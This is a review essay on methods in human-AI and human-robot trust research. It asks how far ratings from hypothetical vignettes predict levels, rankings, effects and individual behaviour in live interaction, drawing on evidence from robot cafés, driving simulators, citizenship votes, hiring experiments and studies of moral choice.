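# Hypothetical vignettes and real interaction in studies of trust in AI and robots: what transfers and what does not

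## What vignette studies and live studies of trust each measure

Research on trust in robots and artificial intelligence (AI) examines when people are willing to depend on a machine, mainly through two kinds of study. In a vignette study, a person at home might read a paragraph about a robot that guides visitors out of a building in an emergency, then rate how far they would trust it. This measures their opinion of a robot they have never met. In a live study, the person might stand in a corridor with an alarm sounding while a robot sets off to the left, and the study measures whether they follow it.

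The first study uses a vignette, a short description of a situation, in text, pictures or video, that people judge without taking part in it. The second uses a live interaction, in which a person deals directly with a working system that responds to what they do. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) found 1,156 empirical articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI, including robots. This literature includes both kinds of study, and "trust" does not mean the same thing in all of the articles.

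### Trust as an attitude

Researchers mostly work from two definitions of trust. The older one comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions" of a second, based on the expectation that the second will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the second. On this account, a person is vulnerable only if they have something important to lose.

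Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machinery. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will "help achieve an individual's goals in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They called trust an attitude rather than a willingness because they adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and lack of time also affect what people do. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but never have time to do so.

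The two guide-robot studies measure different links in the chain. A reader of the vignette can report a belief (the robot probably knows the building), an attitude (I would trust it) and an intention (I would follow it), but the researcher doesn't observe any behavior. The live study records whether people follow the robot, but it measures their beliefs, attitudes and intentions only if the researcher also asks questions. Much research on automation has also left out these earlier links. Most of it, according to Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, related a machine's reliability to how much operators used it, often without measuring trust.

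Both definitions also require vulnerability, but someone who rates an imaginary guide robot loses nothing by being wrong. Their rating is closer to a forecast of the attitude they would hold under risk. A live study does not necessarily make participants vulnerable either. A volunteer who follows a laboratory robot around an empty office may reasonably assume that the experimenter will keep them safe. In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) point out that robot researchers often refer to vulnerability without investigating it directly.

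Some philosophers argue that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust needs a partner capable of good will or of answering to a commitment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that how people treat these systems is a separate question. They cite an early study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is probably enough to justify using the word in psychology. But a participant who gives a robot a high trust rating might mean that it will find the exit, which Everett and colleagues call performance trust, or that it is honest and means well, which they call moral trust. Researchers cannot tell which one the participant had in mind from a single question about "trust".

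### Trustworthiness, reliance and compliance

Trustworthiness concerns the system, and Everett and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Actual trustworthiness is whether the system has the qualities that would justify trust, and perceived trustworthiness is whether people think it does. Engineers can work directly on actual trustworthiness, but people form their own impressions of it, sometimes from irrelevant cues.

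Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. In an example from Benk and colleagues, a physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Compliance is narrower and means doing what a system asks or instructs. A guard who stops watching the monitors because a patrol robot is on duty is relying on the robot but not complying with it, because the robot made no request.

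Suppose the guide robot is trustworthy because it has an accurate map and has led every fire drill without a mistake. A visitor does not trust it because it looks scuffed and hesitates at corners. But the robot's screen displays an instruction to follow, a fire warden shouts at everyone to obey it, and the visitor follows. The visitor is both complying with the robot and relying on it, while trusting it very little. A camera in the corridor would record the same path for this visitor as for one who trusted the robot completely.

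Mayer and colleagues described how an employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal, or because the employee has no alternative. To an observer, this looks like trust. Requiring people to use automation does not guarantee that they will rely on it, either. Lewis and colleagues note that operators have found ways to disable automation they distrust, even when employers or regulators require them to use it.

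The distinction matters because accidents result from what people do. Lee and See describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Both are cases of overreliance, which means relying on a system when it is wrong. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error when they rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

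### From a paragraph to a robot in the room

A study's medium is the form in which the system reaches the participant, and study designers have more options than text or a live robot. *Interactive Vignettes* (Lee, Sakashita and colleagues, 2021) arranges these options by fidelity, from static descriptions to full in-person studies. The examples in the table come from that paper's survey of the field and from two systematic reviews: *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), which covers agents that look almost human, and *A Systematic Review of Attitudes, Anxiety, Acceptance, and Trust Towards Social Robots* (Naneva, Sarda Gou and colleagues, 2020).

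| Medium | What it adds | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A situation, and a role for the system in it | Readers judge robots in a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley |
| Picture or sound | Looks or voice | Participants judge how human a robot seems from its photograph |
| Video | Movement and timing | Viewers react to different ways in which a robot gives advice |
| On-screen simulation | Response to the participant | Participants play tic-tac-toe with a simulated robot |
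| Virtual reality | A simulated space around the participant | Participants meet realistic human avatars |
| Live robot | A shared room | Participants sit a mock interview with a humanlike robot |

Participants who read a text vignette have to imagine the robot. Of two people who read "guide robot", one may picture a vacuum cleaner and the other a humanoid, so they rate different machines on the same scale. A photograph shows every participant the same robot. Video adds its speed, its hesitation and how close it comes, but most video vignettes show the scene from a third person's viewpoint, so the participant watches somebody else being guided.

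Recorded video cannot react to the viewer. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) illustrates this with the finding from developmental psychology that babies interact happily with their mothers over live video but become very distressed when the video is a recording. The recording lacks contingency, meaning that what the mother does no longer depends on what the baby does. For that reason the study, which used animated videos, avoided scenarios that normally need interaction.

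In an on-screen simulation, unlike a vignette, the robot can respond to some of what the participant does. Lee, Sakashita and colleagues built a browser-based virtual design studio where participants moved about with keyboard and mouse and played tic-tac-toe against a robot at a drawing board. In one version, the robot moved towards and away from the board to signal whose turn it was, followed the participant's position, and reacted to the result of the game. The software could log participants' positions and where they looked, moment by moment. Such a study can measure behaviour as well as opinions, though only behaviour towards a simulated robot.

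A live robot is in the same room as the participant, so it can pose a physical risk that a robot on a screen cannot. Unlike most other automation, robots move around and can injure people who work near them, as Rezaei Khavas (2021) observes in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*.

Consequences are a separate matter from the medium, though discussions of "real" studies often run the two together. McKenna and colleagues sort the ways in which a robot can make a person vulnerable into four:

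- the person needs the robot to complete a task and does not know how competent it is;
- the robot asks for personal information and the person does not know what will happen to it;
- the person can lose money in an economic game;
- the person is close to a large, heavy robot.

Only the last of these needs a robot in the room. A researcher can pay online participants according to whether they were right to take a simulated robot's advice, or run a live study in which the participant's choice has no consequences. Researchers therefore need to choose the stakes, meaning what the participant stands to gain or lose, separately from the setting. A live study without stakes may resemble the emergency corridor less than its setting suggests.

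### Why researchers use vignettes

The first reasons to run a study online are money and time. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people respond when a robot offers them a gift, notes that recruiting through online platforms is faster and cheaper than bringing people to a laboratory, and that the participants are more varied. Lee, Sakashita and colleagues paid their 100 participants six dollars each for about 25 minutes, or 600 dollars in total. Few laboratories could put that many people in front of a physical robot, one at a time, for a similar sum. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes online video as practically the only way to study human-robot interaction during the COVID-19 pandemic.

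Control is the more scientific reason for using video. A live robot may stall or mishear in one session and work properly in the next, whereas a video plays the same way every time, so a difference between two groups is easier to trace to what the researcher changed. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) accept that studies of autonomous robots in real settings can have the highest ecological validity, meaning the closest resemblance to the conditions the researcher wants to know about, but they use video because practical difficulties limit what real-world studies can do.

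Vignettes can also describe situations that researchers may not expose volunteers to, such as a fire, a battlefield or a runaway trolley. Other studies concern machines that do not exist. Lee, Sakashita and colleagues simulated their drawing robot because they were still developing it and wanted to compare designs before building the hardware. Even when a robot is on sale, many laboratories do not own one.

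These savings come with lower-quality data. Online participants skim, so researchers have to add checks to find out who read the scenario. The tic-tac-toe study's analysis omitted 13 of the 100 participants because they did not finish. Ordinary vignette studies also record only how participants say they would respond.

Vignettes dominate some areas of robot research more than others. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of trust and the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human figures can provoke. In 42 of them, participants only saw or read recorded material such as images, videos or transcripts; ten used direct interaction and one used both. Twenty-five of the studies concerned robots, but only seven had participants encounter a physical robot. Cirasa and Conti (2025) reviewed research on trust and cultural background in human-robot interaction and found seven studies that met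 their criteria, none of which involved direct interaction with a physical robot.

Naneva and colleagues found the reverse. Of the 27 studies of trust in social robots that they could sort by type of exposure, 20 had people interact with a robot in the same place, six showed or described one, and one did neither. The subject matter probably explains much of the disagreement. Researchers studying the uncanny valley need a series of figures running from mechanical to human, which is cheap to assemble as photographs but very expensive to build as hardware. Naneva and colleagues included only studies of robots with physical bodies.

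Indirect studies make up a larger share of the evidence when it is counted by participants instead of by studies. The six indirect studies in that review averaged about 96 people each, against about 45 for the 20 direct ones. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) found 22 live studies and six that used video, but the video studies had 402 of the 1,180 participants, 273 of them in a single online study. A reader who gives more weight to larger samples will, often without noticing, give more weight to people who never met the robot.

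Anyone who commissions or approves a guide robot wants to know what people will do when it leads them down a corridor. Most will have to rely on ratings from people who read a description or watched a video. Whether those ratings predict what people do with the robot depends partly on what the prediction has to get right, such as which of two robots people will follow more readily or how many people will follow at all.

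## Deciding what a vignette result has to predict

Suppose a museum is considering the guide robot, and the only evidence comes from 200 people who read a description of it and gave it an average trust rating of 60 out of 100. The museum could use this result to estimate how much real visitors would trust the robot. With a few more questions, the same study could help it choose between two robots, decide whether to add a spoken explanation of the route, or predict which visitors will be reluctant to use the robot. All these uses depend on transfer, meaning that a finding from one medium also holds in another. But each use requires a different kind of transfer, and a study's findings may transfer in one way but not another.

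### Four claims

Let V(a) be the average rating of robot *a* from people who read about it, and L(a) the average from people who meet it. Vᵢ and Lᵢ are person *i*'s ratings after reading about a robot and after meeting it.

| Claim | Question about the guide robot | The claim transfers if |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How much will visitors trust robot *a*? | V(a) = L(a) |
| Ranking | Will they trust *a* more than *b*? | V(a) > V(b) and L(a) > L(b) |
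| Effect of a design feature | How much trust does a spoken explanation add? | V(with) − V(without) = L(with) − L(without) |
| Individual prediction | Which visitors will trust it more? | Vᵢ and Lᵢ correlate strongly across people |

In practice the equalities only have to hold within some margin, and that margin determines how many participants a test of transfer needs. A level claim also requires the same measure in both media, because an average rating of 60 out of 100 does not predict that 60% of visitors will follow the robot.

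Suppose people who read about two robots rate the silent one 50 and the one that explains its route 60, while people who meet the robots rate them 70 and 80. The vignette ratings are 20 points too low, but the explanation adds 10 points in both media. The difference between the two effects, (80 − 70) − (60 − 50), is zero, which statisticians would describe as no interaction between the medium and the feature. Both the effect of the explanation and the ranking of the robots therefore transfer.

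A vignette can predict a ranking correctly but get the size of the effect wrong. If the people who met the robots had rated them 70 and 73, the explaining robot would still have come first, but the vignette would have overestimated the effect of the explanation by a factor of more than three.

### Effects that transfer when averages do not

Researchers who compare driving simulators with real roads use a similar distinction. A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same measurements as real driving, and relative validity if a change in conditions affects driving in the same way in both. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on simulators, gives the example of drivers tested drunk and sober in each setting. Even if their scores differ between simulator and road, the simulator has relative validity if alcohol changes the scores similarly in both.

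Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) ran a test of this kind in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*. They gave 24 drivers a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the active compound in cannabis. The higher dose increased weaving within the lane by about 2.5 centimetres on the road and 3.0 in the simulator. The lower dose increased it by 1.4 centimetres on the road and 0.9 in the simulator, but only the increase on the road was statistically significant, so a researcher with only the simulator might have concluded that the lower dose was harmless.

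The same drivers also followed a car that kept changing speed. After the lower dose, they reacted 0.95 seconds later than on the placebo on the road, but only 0.12 seconds later in the simulator. After the higher dose, the delay was about 0.45 seconds in both. The test for an interaction was not significant, yet Veldstra and colleagues concluded that car following in the two settings was not comparable. They warn that a non-significant difference does not show that two effects are the same, because the study may have had too few participants.

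In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) showed 97 people online videos of a mobile robot signalling, for example, that it was about to turn, and then showed the same signals live to 139 museum visitors. People interpreted 65% of the messages correctly online but only 35% in the museum. Over both settings together, they interpreted 55% correctly when the robot used speech and gestures, and 42% when it used coloured lights. Schreiter and colleagues add that understanding of the lights fell more in the museum, though they report no test of that difference. If they are right, the videos understated the advantage of speech and gestures. The study measured understanding, and trust might not change in the same way.

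Other robot research gives no general rule about what transfers to live interaction. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) cites some experiments in which online effects also appeared in person, differing only in size, and others in which video and live results differed qualitatively.

### Averages and individuals

Even when averages transfer well from one medium to another, individuals may rank differently in each. Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, tested 79 younger and older drivers in a simulator and 62 of them on the road. In both settings, older drivers did worse overall and at changing lanes, keeping in lane and controlling speed, but there was no age difference in stopping or turning. The differences between age groups therefore matched very closely across the two settings.

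But individual drivers' scores correlated significantly between the simulator and the road on only three of six measures, and speed control was not among them. The simulator correctly showed that older drivers controlled their speed less well, but it poorly predicted which drivers would have that difficulty on the road.

Groeger and Murphy reported a worse result in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*. Their 30 drivers performed similarly in two simulators, and harder scenarios had the expected effects in both. But simulator performance bore little relation to the errors that an expert assessor recorded when the same people drove on real roads. Some of that mismatch may come from the measures, since the simulators recorded variables such as reaction time and lane position while the assessor counted faults. A trust study that compares a questionnaire with behaviour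 has the same difficulty.

### The ice-cream robot

Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024), in *Imagination vs. Reality*, asked nearly identical questions of people who had imagined a service robot and people who had just used one. The robot, BonBot, serves ice cream from behind glass in a Swedish café, where customers choose their flavours and toppings in an app. Sixty-three people on a university campus answered after reading a short scenario about walking into such a shop, and 65 customers answered outside the café after BonBot had served them.

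Both groups rated how much they accepted the robot for this task and how excited they were to see robots in real life. They also said whether they would prefer a human or a robot to serve them, and chose the robot they would prefer for the job from three pictures: Panda, an industrial arm that resembles BonBot; Aila, which is moderately humanlike; and Erica, which looks very much like a woman.

| Result | Imagined (63 people) | Served (65 people) | Claim it bears on |
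|---|---|---|---|
| Mean acceptance out of 100 | 82.9 | 94.5 | Level |
| Preferred a robot to a human server | 18 (29%) | 36 (55%) | Level and ranking |
| Chose Panda, Aila, Erica | 46, 13, 4 | 46, 16, 3 | Ranking |
| Variation in acceptance associated with enthusiasm | 9% | 16.5% | None of the four |

The levels of acceptance and preference did not match. People who imagined the robot accepted it almost 12 points less, and the share who preferred a robot server was 27 percentage points lower. The overall difference in preference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but follow-up tests of each answer separately found no significant differences.

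Adding 12 points to the next vignette result would be a mistake, because vignettes may not always underestimate acceptance. In *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026), a talking animated robot face guided people through a wiring repair. Those who connected virtual wires online rated its trustworthiness and competence at 5.74 out of 7, while 20 people who handled real wires and clips gave it 4.87. This gap ran in the opposite direction from the one at the café. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Frederiksen suggests that people judged the system more cautiously when they had to worry about mistakes with real hardware, but the two samples were not matched, so this is only a possible explanation.

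The campus group, who read the vignette, and the customers ranked the three robots' appearance in the same order, with almost identical numbers, but they differed on whether they wanted a robot or a human to serve them. On campus, 45 of 63 people preferred a human, while the customers had no clear preference, with 36 choosing the robot and 29 a human. The vignette alone would have correctly predicted how customers ranked the robots' appearance, but it would have wrongly suggested that they preferred a human server.

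Even the agreement about appearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the customers had just been served ice cream by an arm much like Panda, while neither group had been served by Aila or Erica. The customers were therefore comparing a robot similar to one they had met with two they had to imagine.

**Effect of a design feature.** The study did not test how a design feature affects acceptance, which would have required at least two versions of the robot, say with and without a face, in both the scenario and the café. A choice among three pictures shows which robot people like best, but not how much a face would raise or lower acceptance. Enthusiasm is a characteristic of the customer, not a design feature.

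**Individual prediction.** In both groups, people who were more enthusiastic about robots tended to accept this one more. This doesn't show that the vignette identified the people who would accept the real robot. Nobody answered in both media, so there are no pairs of Vᵢ and Lᵢ to correlate.

The enthusiasm result cannot show whether a person's imagined acceptance of the robot predicts their actual acceptance. The percentages in the table correspond to correlations between enthusiasm and acceptance of about 0.30 on campus and 0.41 at the café. Even if both held in a single population, the correlation between imagined and actual acceptance could be anything from about −0.75 to 0.99, because enthusiasm accounts for so little of either. At the lower end, people who accepted the robot more in the scenario would tend to accept it less in the café. Wzietek and colleagues propose giving the same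 people the questionnaire before and after they use the robot, which would allow this correlation to be measured directly.

### Self-selection and other limits

The two groups differed in more than whether they had met the robot. The campus group was largely students at a technically oriented university and had a mean age of 24.7, while the customers had a mean age of 37.5. More importantly, the customers had chosen to visit a robot café. Because of this self-selection, they may already have differed from people who don't visit. For example, someone who dislikes robots can buy ice cream elsewhere and so would not be in the live sample.

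The customers were indeed more enthusiastic about robots, at 83 points against 73, though the visit itself may have raised their enthusiasm. But the two groups were almost equally accepting of robots in the workforce generally, at 76 on campus and 79 at the café, which fits less well with self-selection. If the café had simply attracted people who favour robots everywhere, that gap would probably have been larger. Engineering students may favour robots for reasons of their own, however, so the small gap doesn't rule out self-selection.

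Most comparisons between users and non-users in the field have the same problem. The market research firm J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population and 34% of non-riders in cities where robotaxis operate. The firm attributes the difference to experience. A year earlier, however, it described robotaxi riders as adopters of new technology, and such people were probably more confident before their first ride. In that earlier study, 47% of riders reported gaining trust during a ride, so experience may well explain part of the gap, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

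In *Research Participant Selection Bias in the Workshop Using Socially Assistive Robots*, Igarashi, Sugawara and colleagues (2023) invited 100 households in a Japanese town to a workshop on robots that assist people in daily life, and 20 older people came. Developers often intend these robots for socially isolated people, but only one of the 20 counted as isolated, compared with 38% of older people in Japan. The participants also scored higher on openness to new things, 4.55 against 3.46 on a seven-point scale, though this difference is only a rough guide because the comparison group was 49 women in their early eighties. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agents in Health Care*, a review of 31 studies, found that many relied on volunteers who had answered flyers or emails or had downloaded the app under study. It warns that such people tend to rate new technology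 more favourably.

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) separates differences between the people in two settings from differences between the settings themselves. Researchers can adjust statistically for characteristics they have measured, such as age and enthusiasm, but this does not remove differences between the settings. The paper's example uses trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect of such loans in a seventh, where interest rates and loan sizes differ. Adding borrowers in each country would make each estimate more precise but would not add comparisons between lending conditions. Similarly, the ice-cream study has only one campus and one café, so adding a thousand customers would not separate the effect of meeting the robot from the effects of everything else that was different about the café.

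Ceiling effects are another limit. At the café, 54 of 65 people gave the maximum acceptance score of 100, as did 26 of 63 on campus. When most people are at the top of a scale, it can hardly measure anything that would raise their acceptance. On campus, women's acceptance scores were 12 points higher than men's, but at the café the difference was only one point. The difference may disappear when people meet the robot, or the scale may have had no room to show it.

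The customers may also have felt some pressure to approve. The researchers questioned them in person just outside the shop, minutes after they had chosen to use its robot. Giving a low score would have been impolite and would have meant admitting they had chosen badly. The live ratings may therefore be too high, in which case some of the 12-point gap comes from error in the live study.

### Which decisions need which kind of transfer

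Decisions that involve a threshold require knowing the absolute level. A fire-safety officer has to know how many visitors will follow the guide robot, and how many would still follow it down a blocked corridor. Knowing that visitors trust it more than another robot is little help if half of them would stay behind with either. Forecasts of how many customers a robot café will attract also require the level. The review chapter *Simulator Validity* makes a similar distinction for driving. It judges relative validity sufficient for most research, training and assessment, but says on-road measurements will generally be necessary where absolute values matter.

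A museum that has already decided to buy one of two robots at the same price needs only the ranking. If the better robot costs more, or if its spoken explanation delays the evacuation by a few seconds, the museum also needs the size of the effect, because a gain of 10 points might justify the extra expense or delay when a gain of three would not. For a researcher testing a theory that explanations increase trust, the effect may only need to have the same direction in vignettes and in real interaction.

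Predicting individual behaviour matters when an organisation treats people differently according to their answers. An employer might use a vignette questionnaire to decide which guards need extra training before they work with a patrol robot, or who is likely to stop watching the monitors. Good agreement between group averages does not justify this, as the speed-control scores of Aksan and colleagues' drivers show. The employer would need evidence from the same guards answering the questionnaire and then working with the robot.

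## What hypothetical answers have predicted in voting, hiring, spending and moral choice

Some political scientists, sociologists, economists and psychologists have compared answers to hypothetical questions with what people did when the choice was real. Their comparisons cover votes, job applications, purchases and decisions to hurt somebody. None involves a robot, but they offer a baseline for how well a vignette predicts effects, levels and individual behaviour.

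### Effects: votes on citizenship and replies to job applicants

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents could become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin and language skills, and accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, treated these votes as a vignette experiment with real consequences. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities invented applicants described by the same attributes, and compared each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect in the ballots.

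Country of origin mattered most in the ballots. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey reproduced this only in some formats. Some respondents read about applicants in a paragraph (a vignette), and others saw the same facts in a table (a conjoint design). They judged applicants one at a time or in pairs, and one group shown pairs had to choose between the two applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues later gave this forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

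| Survey format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Pairs in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

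The errors are the differences between the survey and the ballots across 21 attribute effects. Showing pairs of applicants in a table came closest to the ballots and almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants. The single-paragraph format looked most like the leaflets and is probably the most common in social science, but it showed no statistically significant effect of origin. The penalty was also absent from the university sample's answers, so a good format did not make up for a poorly matched sample.

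Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who compare two applicants are more attentive. Inattention shrinks the measured effect. If a spoken explanation adds 20 points to attentive readers' trust in a robot, but 30% of readers give every robot the same rating, the study will measure an effect of 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. The evidence that pairs reduce inattention is weaker than it looks, because respondents who saw pairs judged 20 applicants instead of ten and so had more chances to reject somebody. They also took only about 60% more time to judge twice as many applicants.

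Even the best format underestimated the rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants when they had rejected 37%. A researcher could have relied on this survey to learn what voters held against an applicant, but not to estimate how many applicants they would reject.

The results from German employers were much less encouraging. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge similar applicants in an online survey, telling them the applicants were fictitious. The 480 employers who finished the survey each read eight short applications, then saw all eight candidates on one page and decided whom to invite.

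A Turkish name reduced an applicant's chance of an invitation by seven percentage points when the vacancies were real but made no difference in the survey, so the survey alone would have missed the discrimination. In the survey, applicants who had started university and dropped out did five points worse than those who had never gone. In the real applications they did 2.8 points better, a statistically insignificant difference.

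The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% for the real vacancies and 59% in the survey, but the survey got the effects wrong. In the Swiss study, the survey got the effects right but not the overall level. The rates here may be close partly by luck, because the applicants in the survey had more varied grades and qualifications.

Forster and Neugebauer tried to reconcile the two sets of results by restricting the analysis to employers who took part in both experiments, to respondents who made hiring decisions alone, and to the first application each respondent read. None of these restrictions made the results agree. Neither did using the side-by-side comparison on the survey's final page, so the success of paired formats in Switzerland may not generalise.

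Pickett (2025) argues that the comparison is invalid because the two experiments differed in names, photographs and background stories, among other things. In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer still call the experiments nearly identical. Pickett's objection has some merit because the disputed effects are only a few points, and a different photograph could plausibly shift a reaction by that much. But most vignettes about robots match the real situation far less closely than this survey did, so the result is still a reason for caution when using them as forecasts.

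The two real decisions also placed different burdens on the people making them. A Swiss voter read a few lines about a stranger and marked yes or no, much as a survey respondent does, while an employer who invites an applicant has to find time for an interview. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may predict decisions better when the burden is small. If so, a vignette should better predict whether an office worker accepts a written recommendation from an AI system than whether a visitor follows a robot through smoke.

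### Levels: prices and electric shocks

Economists have studied errors in the level most thoroughly. They call the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both the price people said they would pay and the price they would really pay. They expressed the bias as a ratio:

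hypothetical bias = stated willingness to pay ÷ real willingness to pay

On average, people overstated what they would pay for a product by about 21%, saying €121 when they would really pay €100. The overstatement was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers put the most effort into choosing.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people directly for the most they would pay was more accurate than calculating it from their choices among products with different features and prices. The indirect method's bias was about 10 percentage points higher, although many marketing researchers prefer it because they distrust direct questions. In Switzerland, however, comparing applicants side by side gave the best estimates of effects. A format that shows well which features matter may therefore still be poor at measuring a level, such as how much people would pay.

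Hypothetical answers can be much less accurate when a choice involves harming someone. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave each participant £20 and 20 chances to spend up to £1 on reducing or stopping an electric shock to another volunteer. A random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. The supposed volunteer was working for the researchers and the video of the shocks was a recording, but participants had met this person and felt a mild shock themselves. The 20 people who did the task kept £12.52 on average, while another 26 who only read a short description said they would keep an average of £1.53.

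The wording of the question probably accounts for part of this gap. The written version asked whether people would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The reported average and spread match those of a group in which two people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. Participants in the real task could spend part of the money, and on average they spent about 37 pence per shock.

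FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the hypothetical version gradually more realistic. In the most realistic one, 15 people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and made all 20 decisions, but the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people who had real money. The group was small, but the result suggests that the gap came less from the missing money than from how little people learned about the situation from the written version. It also suggests that trust studies could predict behavior better by having people make a series of specific choices, even without paying them according to the outcome.

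*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) found that hypothetical answers also overstated people's reluctance to cause harm. Students in Belgium faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would receive a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who read a description of the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

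No mouse received a shock. Afterwards the students said they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely sure, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also reported feeling very uncomfortable, which suggests they did not think the experiment was staged.

### Individuals: moral dilemmas and donated data

Both groups of students first answered ten written dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. The live group did this one or two weeks before they saw the mice. Among students who read about the mice, those who found such sacrifices more acceptable were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). Among students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant.

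Critics directly tested whether written dilemmas predict real choices less well than they predict hypothetical choices. The difference was not significant, so the study does not establish that they do. In a reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agree that the study had too few participants to settle the question, but they still think researchers can learn little about behaviour from the written dilemmas.

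The written answers did predict how students felt about their decision in the live session. Those who had been more accepting of such sacrifices felt less doubt and discomfort and, if they pressed the button, did so sooner. A trust questionnaire might similarly be better at predicting how comfortable people will feel following a guide robot than whether they will follow it.

Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, compared the same people's stated intentions and later choices. In a 2022 online survey in Hungary, respondents read about research projects that would collect people's social media data and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. Nine months later, the researchers invited them to a real project of this kind. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% consented but only 21% delivered their data.

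The correlation between stated willingness and actual donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. About 35% of the people who gave the maximum score of 10 donated, compared with about 8% of those who gave a zero. The rating was therefore useful for finding likely donors, but most people who gave a 10 still did not donate.

Different characteristics also predicted willingness and donation. People who scored high on openness, a personality trait, said they were much more willing but were no more likely to donate. Education had no significant effect on willingness, yet the predicted chance of donating rose from under 10% for the least educated to over 30% for university graduates. Donating required people to download files from Facebook and Google and upload them to another site, and 24% of the invited group gave up during the upload. Education may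 have been a proxy for the technical skill this required.

Trust researchers often use vignettes to find out what kind of person trusts machines. The Hungarian results suggest that such a study could correctly identify who says they trust a machine but misidentify who will use it. But the nine-month delay may have weakened the relationship. Kmetty and Stefkovics cite a study that asked for Facebook data immediately after the survey. About 80% of its participants were willing to donate and only about a third did, but much the same characteristics predicted willingness and donation.

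### Which way the errors should push stated trust

A hypothetical choice has no real consequences. People can say they would pay €2,000 for a bicycle without having €2,000, and they can promise to follow the guide robot without risking a dead end. The lack of risk should make stated trust too high. But the benefits are also missing, which could make stated trust too low. Imaginary money had little influence on the people who read about the shocks, and someone who reads about an AI system may undervalue the hours of dull checking it would save. Whether stated trust is too high or too low overall depends on whether the machine's risks or its benefits are harder to appreciate from a description.

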